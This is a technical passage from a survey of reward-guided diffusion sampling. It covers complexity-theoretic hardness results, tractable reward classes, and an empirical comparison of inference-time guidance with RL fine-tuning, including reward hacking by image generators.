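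One quadratic reward is just as easy. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) points out that a noisy observation of the whole sample, with equal noise in every direction, looks like a partly denoised sample once it is rescaled. The ordinary random sampler can therefore start from the rescaled observation at the matching noise level. For the reward $-\|x-a\|^2$ with $\lambda = 1$, the observation is $a$, the matching level has $\alpha_t = \sqrt{2/3}$, and the starting point is $\sqrt{2/3}\,a$. In the running Gaussian example with $a = 3$, the resulting samples have mean 2 and variance 1/3, which is the exact tilt.

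*Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions* (2026) describes such a matching between noise levels. For a penalty of $\frac{s}{2}\|x\|^2$, noise level $\sigma$ in the tilted problem corresponds to a lower noise level in the original problem, which is at most $1/\sqrt{1+s}$.

### A penalty in one direction

Moitra and colleagues prove that sampling can be NP-hard with a penalty along a single direction, even though one might expect this to be easier than a penalty along all directions. Their proof encodes the PARTITION problem in the reward. The problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_d$ can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, the list 3, 1, 1, 1 can be split this way because $3 = 1+1+1$.

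Let the prior choose each coordinate of $x$ to be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so its samples are the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube. A corner assigns each number to a group, and the sum $a \cdot x$ is the difference between the groups. The reward, with $\lambda = 1$, is

$$r(x) = -(d+5)\,(a\cdot x)^2.$$

The coordinates of the prior are independent, so its scores have a simple closed form and nothing about the prior is hard to compute. The proof then goes as follows:

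1. A corner that splits the numbers equally has weight $e^0 = 1$.
2. At any other corner, $a \cdot x$ is a nonzero whole number, so the weight is at most $e^{-(d+5)}$.
3. There are at most $2^d$ such corners, and their total weight is at most $2^d e^{-(d+5)}$, which is less than 0.01.
4. If an equal split exists, swapping the groups gives another, so the equal splits have a total weight of at least 2.

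The tilted distribution therefore puts at least $2/2.01$, or 99.5%, of its probability on solutions when any exist. The puzzle can then be solved by running the sampler once, rounding each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$, and checking the sums. The check always fails if there is no solution, and succeeds more than 90% of the time if there is one, even with a slightly inaccurate sampler. A fast sampler would thus solve an NP-hard problem in randomised polynomial time.

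Plug-in guidance also fails on this example. At pure noise, the clean estimate is the centre of the cube, where $a \cdot x = 0$. The prior never produces the centre, yet the reward there is perfect and its gradient is zero. The exact value function at pure noise is $\log Z$, essentially the log of the fraction of corners that solve the puzzle.

An important limitation of the proof is that PARTITION is hard only if the numbers may be exponentially large. When they are small, a standard algorithm solves it quickly by keeping a table of reachable sums. A hundred numbers of about 30 digits each would correspond to a measurement with noise of roughly $10^{-32}$, far more precise than any instrument can achieve. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the magnitude of the coefficients, though Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists.

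### Hardness with ordinary coefficients

When the reward depends on many directions, sampling can be intractable even without large coefficients. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear measurements with moderate noise, as in deblurring and MRI. The proof relies on the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

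The basic hardness argument uses a prior over pairs $(s, f(s))$, where $s$ is a random bit string and $f$ is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. One can easily draw a pair by picking $s$ and computing $f(s)$. But if the measurement reveals only $f(s)$, a posterior sample must contain an $s$ that produces it, so the sampler would have to invert $f$.

This first version is incomplete because many pairs blend together at medium noise levels, which might make the prior's scores hard to compute too. Gupta and colleagues therefore hide each bit of $f(s)$ in the fine structure of a coordinate. The coordinate follows a Gaussian restricted to evenly spaced points, and the bit determines whether those points shift by half the spacing. Moderate noise blurs the points together and erases the bit, leaving a simple distribution. At low noise, $s$ can be identified from the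 sample. A neural network of polynomial size can then approximate the scores at every noise level, so unguided sampling is fast even though posterior sampling is not.

Under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, sampling time must grow exponentially with the number of measurements. Rejection sampling, which draws from the prior until a sample fits the data, is then nearly the best general method. If a sample fits each measurement one time in ten, independently, 20 measurements take about $10^{20}$ draws. The theorem also means that particle methods cannot, in general, succeed with a polynomial number of particles.

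Bruna and Han reach a similar conclusion using a model from physics. On the corners of the cube, a quadratic reward $-\frac{1}{2}x^\top Q x$ gives an *Ising model*, a standard model of interacting magnets. Under an assumption close to the one above, earlier work on these models implies that no fast sampler handles all cases in which the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $Q$ differ by more than 2. Sampling remains hard even when a narrow Gaussian replaces each corner.

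Their paper also contains a positive result. Any measurement noise includes some amount that is equal in every direction, and the diffusion sampler can deal with that part exactly, as in the denoising case. What remains is a sharper measurement of a smoother prior, which is often easier to sample. The remaining problem is provably easy if

$$(q_{\max} - q_{\min})\,\chi < 1,$$

where $q_{\max}$ and $q_{\min}$ are the extreme eigenvalues of $Q$. The number $\chi$ is the largest variance, in any direction, that the prior can still have after an equally noisy observation of every coordinate with precision $q_{\max}$. A measurement that is about equally informative in all directions passes this test, while a penalty in one direction passes only if it is weak or the prior has little variance left. For the cube, $\chi = 1$, so the method works up to a gap of 1. Evidence based on a weaker notion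 of hardness suggests that general methods start to fail at the same point.

### Rewards that curve upwards

Moitra and colleagues found that the sign of a quadratic reward matters. A reward that grows with distance, $r(x) = \frac{1}{2}\|Lx\|^2$, favours unusual samples, and researchers use such bonuses to search for rare or novel ones. Here $L$ is a matrix with $k$ rows, so the reward depends on only $k$ directions. The method rests on an identity called the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform. In one dimension it is

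$$e^{u^2/2} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[e^{uz}\big].$$

The exponential of a quadratic is an average of exponentials of linear functions, so the quadratic tilt is a mixture of linear tilts. The algorithm lays a grid over the possible values of $z$, estimates the weight of each grid point, picks one and samples the corresponding linear tilt. The grid has $k$ dimensions, so the running time grows exponentially with $k$ but only polynomially with the size of the sample.

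The same method can't work for a penalty such as $e^{-u^2/2}$, which can't be written as an average of functions $e^{uz}$ with positive weights. Any such average is convex in $u$, but $e^{-u^2/2}$ has a peak at $u=0$.

In May 2026, Moitra and colleagues extended the method from quadratics to any convex reward $r(x) = f(Ax)$ that depends on $k$ directions and has bounded slope. A convex function lies above all its tangent planes, so a large enough set of tangents traces its shape closely. The algorithm adds up the exponentials of the tangents to get a mixture of linear tilts that is never too small, then removes the excess by rejection sampling. It needs at most

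$$(1 + 4LR)^k$$

tangents, where $L$ is now the steepest slope of $\lambda f$ and $R$ bounds the size of $Ax$. With $LR = 10$, that is 41 tangents for one direction, 1,681 for two and about 116 million for five. Doubling the guidance strength raises the last figure to about 3.5 billion.

Upward curvature doesn't help when $k$ is large. Moitra and colleagues show this with MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. When each $x_i$ is 0 or 1, the reward $\sum (x_i - x_j)^2$, summed over the links, counts the links between the two groups. Multiplying this reward by about $d$ makes the tilt concentrate on the best division. The proof uses only moderate coefficients, so the caveat about PARTITION doesn't apply.

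The tractable class excludes many objectives that people care about. The maximum of several linear scores, which is high when at least one of them is high, is convex. The minimum, which is high only when all of them are high, is concave, and so is the reward for fitting a measurement. A neural network's score is usually neither convex nor concave.

### Wasserstein closeness

Measuring closeness by Wasserstein distance changes which rewards allow efficient sampling, because the solution moves the prior's samples instead of reweighting them. If $r$ is concave, finding where to move a sample is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve quickly. Sampling with the PARTITION penalty is therefore efficient under Wasserstein distance.

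That doesn't solve the puzzle. For the numbers 3, 1, 1, 1, suppose the prior draws the corner $(1,1,1,1)$. A strong penalty moves it to about $(-0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, where $a \cdot x$ is zero but no coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. The problem became easy because the answer can now be something the prior couldn't produce.

| Reward | KL closeness | Wasserstein closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fast | Fast |
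| Convex, few directions | Fast | Fast |
| Convex quadratic, many directions | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Concave quadratic, equal in all directions | Fast | Fast |
| Concave quadratic, one direction | NP-hard with exponentially large coefficients | Fast |
| Concave quadratic, many directions | Hard in general | Fast |

"Fast" for few directions assumes that the number of directions stays fixed as the samples get larger. Under Wasserstein closeness, rewards that depend on few directions needn't be convex, since one can search those directions exhaustively. The NP-hard entry in the last column is for a version of the problem that caps the distance instead of penalizing it.

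### From worst cases to real priors

A hardness theorem shows that every fast algorithm fails on some prior, but that prior need not be one over faces or brain scans. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people use approximate posterior samplers every day and seem to get decent results, and ask what might explain this.

One possibility is that the results are less accurate than they look. Yao and colleagues found in their physics problems that a sampler can produce sharp reconstructions that fit the data even when its samples have the wrong spread. These errors don't show that sampling is intractable, because the problems were small enough to solve by brute force.

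Another possibility is that posterior sampling is easier with natural priors. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, call the prior in the cryptographic proof "bizarre" and suggest that the difficulty may lie only in finding the right region. In a simplified version of that example, an estimate within a distance of 1/3 of the true sample identifies the pair $(s, f(s))$, leaving only a Gaussian to sample. In MRI, classical methods often give a fair reconstruction that can serve as such an estimate.

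The algorithm starts from the rough estimate and runs a random walk that enforces the measurement more tightly in stages. Near the estimate, the prior must be close to *log-concave*, which means that its log-density curves downwards, as a Gaussian's does. If any method, however slow, can reconstruct the sample to within a distance $\rho$, the algorithm gets within $2\rho$ in polynomial time. Nobody has shown that real image priors meet the log-concavity condition, but it is far weaker than requiring the whole prior to have a single peak.

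*Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (Lee, Xu and Chi, 2026) gives a method that needs no rough estimate for a prior with many modes. Each coordinate of the signal is usually exactly zero and otherwise Gaussian, a standard model of sparse data. The method guides a random walk with the gradient of the measurement error and gradually lowers the noise. The gradient is weak at first, much as in reward damping. For many kinds of measurement, including random ones, the walk provably samples the posterior in polynomial time, with close to the fewest measurements possible. The bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the signal's length, which is $10^{18}$ for 1,000 coordinates, before other factors. The result shows that posterior sampling isn't always hard, but the bound gives little information about actual running times.

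A weaker goal is to sample from the posterior only approximately. In *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo*, Parulekar, Rout and colleagues (2025) show that if the reward is concave and the prior has a smooth score, polynomial time is enough to sample from a distribution close to the posterior in *Fisher divergence*. This is the average squared difference between the two distributions' scores, and it is barely affected by how often each mode occurs. If two modes lie far apart, a 50–50 mixture and a 99–1 mixture have almost the same score wherever samples are likely to fall.

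They therefore prove a second guarantee, that the distribution of the same samples is close in KL divergence to the posterior under a slightly noisier prior. This makes the mode frequencies approximately correct, unless they depend on fine detail that the noise erases. In the one-way-function example, the noise erases all the detail that determines these frequencies, so a sampler that guesses $s$ at random meets the second guarantee.

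Other guarantees don't bound computing time. In *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026) treat each direction of a linear measurement separately, relying on the measurement where it is more informative than the partly denoised sample and on the prior elsewhere. They prove that the samples converge to the true posterior as the steps become finer. The theorem doesn't bound the number of steps needed, and if the usual hardness assumptions hold, that number must grow faster than any polynomial for some priors.

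Even unguided sampling looks harder in the worst case than in practice. *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) proves that, with approximate scores, some $d$-dimensional distributions need about $\sqrt{d}$ rounds of score evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 443, but image models often need no more than 100 steps. The bound ignores constants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

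Most of the fast algorithms above, including those for linear and convex rewards, assume exact scores. This assumption strengthens the hardness results on the cube, since sampling remains hard even with perfect scores. But it limits the algorithms, because a trained network can be wrong far from the prior's noisy samples. For example, at $\alpha_t = 0.05$ with $\lambda v$ of length 1, the linear formula evaluates the network about 20 noise standard deviations from the current sample. Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of such errors as an open problem.

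## Guidance compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the prior's weights so that ordinary sampling produces high-reward samples. The hardness results still apply, because training a model and then sampling from it is also an algorithm. If both steps were always fast, together they would solve the NP-hard puzzles quickly. But fine-tuning moves some of the computation from sampling to training, where many samples can share it.

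### The same target

Fine-tuning for a reward often uses reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates samples, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If training also subtracts a penalty of $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from the original prior, its optimum is the tilted distribution with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis of fine-tuning on this result. Guidance and fine-tuning also share the same exact correction to the sampler, the gradient of the value function. Potaptchik and colleagues point out that one can add this gradient during sampling or train it into the weights.

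Training runs often target something other than $p\,e^{r/\beta}$. Many set $\beta$ to zero and simply maximise the reward. Others, such as GARDO, periodically replace the reference model $p$ with the current model, which starts a new stage of training. If each stage reached its optimum, the $k$-th would give $p\,e^{kr/\beta}$, so the guidance strength would keep growing even with $\beta$ fixed.

### When training becomes cheaper

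*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025), which concerns language-model agents, divides the one-time cost by the saving per run to find the break-even point. For guidance, this becomes

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{guided}} - c_{\text{tuned}}},$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training and the other two terms are the costs of one sample.

For the training cost, Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe a run that raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours. Suppose that an ordinary image takes 4 seconds on the same kind of processor, that the tuned model is no slower, and that guidance gives equally good images. Ignore the time spent on scoring and on choosing settings. The break-even points are then as follows:

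| Guidance method | Extra time per image | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, with three candidates stopped after 8 of 40 steps | 2.4 s | 135,000 images |
| Gradient guidance at 2.63 times the usual computation | 6.5 s | 50,000 images |
| Best-of-4 | 12 s | 27,000 images |
| Noise optimisation for three minutes | 176 s | 1,800 images |

The first row uses a formula for compute from *Keystone* (2026), a search method that scores early previews and finishes only the best candidate. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) measured the factor of 2.63 for one guidance method on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and a factor of 1.80 for another.

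These figures depend heavily on the training method. The 90-hour run was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, the first method of its kind for image models. With Flow-GRPO, the break-even point for best-of-4 rises to about 124,000 images. The comparison can also be made in images generated instead of hours. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 300 rounds of 3,840 images, or 1.15 million in total. Best-of-4 generates three extra images for each one it delivers, so it would take 384,000 delivered images to match that total, even ignoring the compute for weight updates.

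The gain from 0.24 to 0.95 also looks larger than it is. He and colleagues measured 0.63 for the same model before training. The difference between 0.24 and 0.63 probably comes from classifier-free guidance, since *Explicit Critic Guidance* switched it off and started from 0.20. Training may therefore partly restore what classifier-free guidance already provides. That still has some value, because a model that works without classifier-free guidance needs one network evaluation per step instead of two.

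Having many objectives strongly favors guidance over fine-tuning. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) notes that developers must repeat post-training for every model, reward and version. For 50 objectives with 200 images each, best-of-4 adds 33 GPU-hours in total, while 50 training runs at 90 GPU-hours each take 4,500.

### Direct comparisons

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests guidance and fine-tuning in the same experiments. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tuned on 40 simple animal prompts, with the aesthetic score as the reward. DDPO is an RL method, and DRaFT backpropagates the reward through the sampler into the weights. DAS, the tempered particle method, leaves the weights unchanged. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between images.

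| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO (fine-tuned) | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT (fine-tuned) | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS (frozen) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

Guidance matched the better of the two fine-tuning methods on the reward without losing any variety. It also improved ImageReward, which neither approach was optimising, while fine-tuning lowered it. Lee and colleagues took each fine-tuned model from just before its quality collapsed, which favoured fine-tuning in one respect. But the table leaves out the extra time DAS needs for every image.

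Their DNA experiment gave a more mixed result. SGDD, a search method for frozen discrete models, reached a predicted gene activity of 8.77, compared with 7.51 for DDPO and 6.05 for DRAKES, which backpropagates the reward into the weights. SGDD's sequences were also almost as varied as unguided ones. SVDD, another search method, reached only 5.06. Active sequences should lie in open chromatin, where the cell's machinery can reach the DNA, and a separate classifier predicted whether each sequence would. SGDD scored 0.22 and DRAKES 0.78, so part of SGDD's high predicted activity may reflect errors in the model that predicts it.

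These results agree with earlier ones in which a small frozen model with Feynman–Kac steering beat a larger fine-tuned model on prompt fidelity. Fine-tuning isn't necessarily the stronger method when guidance can use enough computation per sample.

### Reward hacking that stays in the weights

The most common RL method in this area is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, it generates a group of images and gives each an *advantage*,

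$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

then trains the model to make images with positive advantages more likely. If all the images score nearly the same, the denominator is tiny and meaningless differences in reward become large training signals. He and colleagues found that leaving out the denominator reduced reward hacking slightly.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on GenEval for 2,000 steps, and the results were checked with HPSv3, a preference model not used in training. The run with a KL penalty also left out the denominator.

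| Model | GenEval (trained) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the model got the objects right but produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The penalty prevented this but slowed learning. GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look least trustworthy, which are those that rank much higher in their batch under the training reward than under two other scorers. It also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours good images that differ from the rest. GARDO kept the full gain on GenEval and most of the image quality, though HPSv3 still fell slightly.

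*Explicit Critic Guidance* casts more doubt on KL penalties. Its runs with and without a penalty showed similar reward hacking in their images once they reached similar rewards, so the penalty had mainly delayed the problem. The table doesn't contradict this, because the penalised run stopped at a lower GenEval score. Adding a human-preference reward to GenEval helped more, but the shortcuts could still return with long enough training.

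RL fine-tuning often reduces variety, and Liu and colleagues devote a section of their survey to the problem. The tilted distribution keeps every mode of the prior, although a large $\lambda$ can make the low-reward ones very rare. But an RL run learns only from samples that its current model produces, so once the model stops producing samples from a mode, the run gets no more information about the rewards there. One remedy in the survey, DiverseGRPO, clusters the images for each prompt and gives each image a bonus inversely proportional to the size of its cluster. This raised a measure of diversity by 13% to 18% without lowering quality.

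According to *SwiftExplorer* (2026), training-free guidance methods are less prone to severe reward hacking but still lose variety when the guidance is too strong. A faulty guidance method makes the same kind of error every time someone uses it, but a sample that exploits the scorer does not affect the next one, and setting $\lambda$ to zero restores the original model at once. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, carries its errors into unrelated requests. When He and colleagues trained the same model to render text, with no KL penalty, its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. The developer can reverse the damage by restoring the old weights, if they were kept, or by having trained a removable adapter such as LoRA, a small set of extra matrices added to frozen weights.

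### Training on guided samples

Lee and colleagues' own method, DAV, alternates between guidance and training. In each round, it does the following:

1. Guide the current model with reward gradients and choose among several candidates at each sampling step.
2. Train the model to assign higher probability to the resulting sampling paths.
3. Repeat the search with the updated model.

The second step minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, where $q$ is the distribution of guided paths and $p_\theta$ is the model. This direction of the divergence heavily penalises the model for giving almost no probability to a path the search found, so it encourages the model to cover every mode. Ordinary KL-regularised RL uses the opposite direction.

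After 100 rounds, which took about 14 hours on eight RTX 3090 processors, the model reached an aesthetic score of 8.04 without guidance during sampling. Its diversity was 0.53, better than DDPO or DRaFT but well below the 0.65 of DAS. When Lee and colleagues always searched with the original model instead of the updated one, training failed to raise the aesthetic score. Each new search tilts a model that is already tilted, so the effective guidance strength can grow from round to round, as it does when GARDO resets its reference. This probably explains both the high reward and some of the lost variety.

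Training on guided samples can also teach the model to reproduce the errors of guidance. For DNA, Lee and colleagues excluded the first 80 of 128 sampling steps from training because early estimates of the finished sequence were too unreliable to imitate.

### Guiding a fine-tuned model

One can also fine-tune a model first and guide it afterwards. If fine-tuning reaches the tilt with strength $\lambda_1$ and exact guidance for the same reward adds $\lambda_2$, the result is the tilt with strength $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$. Adding search to the fine-tuned DAV model raised its aesthetic score from 8.04 to 9.18, with the same diversity. ImageReward fell from 0.95 to 0.91, a small change compared with the variation between runs. A version of DAV trained with a KL penalty reached an aesthetic score of 8.66 with search and kept ImageReward at 1.14.

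*Explicit Critic Guidance* tested several ways to guide models that RL had already tuned for HPSv2.1, an earlier version of that preference model. During training, a copy of the diffusion model had learned to predict the final reward from a noisy sample. The gradient of this *critic* guided sampling. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one critic-guided image scored higher than the best of $n$ unguided ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored lower than best-of-$n$ but higher than sequential Monte Carlo and the tuned model alone. Guiding every candidate and then keeping the best one worked best on both models. This guidance isn't zero-shot, because the critic had to be trained for the reward. Every method started from a tuned model, so the experiment doesn't compare fine-tuning with guidance of a frozen pretrained model.

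A fine-tuned model can also guide another model. If training reaches the exact tilt, subtracting the original model's score from the tuned model's score gives $\nabla V_t$, the exact guidance term for the original prior. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* uses a trained pair of weaker models to guide a stronger one. The guidance term is then approximate because the stronger model has a different prior.

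### Which one suits a task

Guidance is well suited to medical imaging because each patient's scan defines a new objective. The user may need only one reconstruction, so a separate training run for each scan would make little sense. Fine-tuning is a better fit for a company that generates millions of images for one stable objective. It also suits applications that need fast responses or can't run the scorer while users wait.

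How often the prior already succeeds matters as much as the number of samples. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, tested how much new computation RL adds. They froze the original model and added vectors to its internal activations, using the same vectors for every prompt, image position and random seed. Vectors fitted to imitate an RL-tuned model recovered 90% to 96% of the reward gain on six image models. RL therefore seems mostly to bring out abilities that the prior already has, though this doesn't mean that guidance can do so with little compute.

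In one of their tests, the original model solved 14.9% of a set of difficult GenEval prompts on the first attempt, and the RL-tuned model solved 79%. Best-of-$n$ with a perfect checker would need at least ten images per prompt to match that, and more if some prompts are much harder than others. Training has a larger advantage when the original model rarely succeeds. He and colleagues trained a model on prompts with one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded about 1% of the time and the tuned model 38%, so a user would need about 100 attempts on average with the original and fewer than three with the tuned model.

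Access to the model can determine the choice between guidance and fine-tuning, regardless of how much compute each needs. Fine-tuning requires the weights and enough memory to train them. Gradient guidance usually needs the weights too, and particle methods need control of the sampler. Best-of-$n$ works even with a hosted model that returns only finished images.
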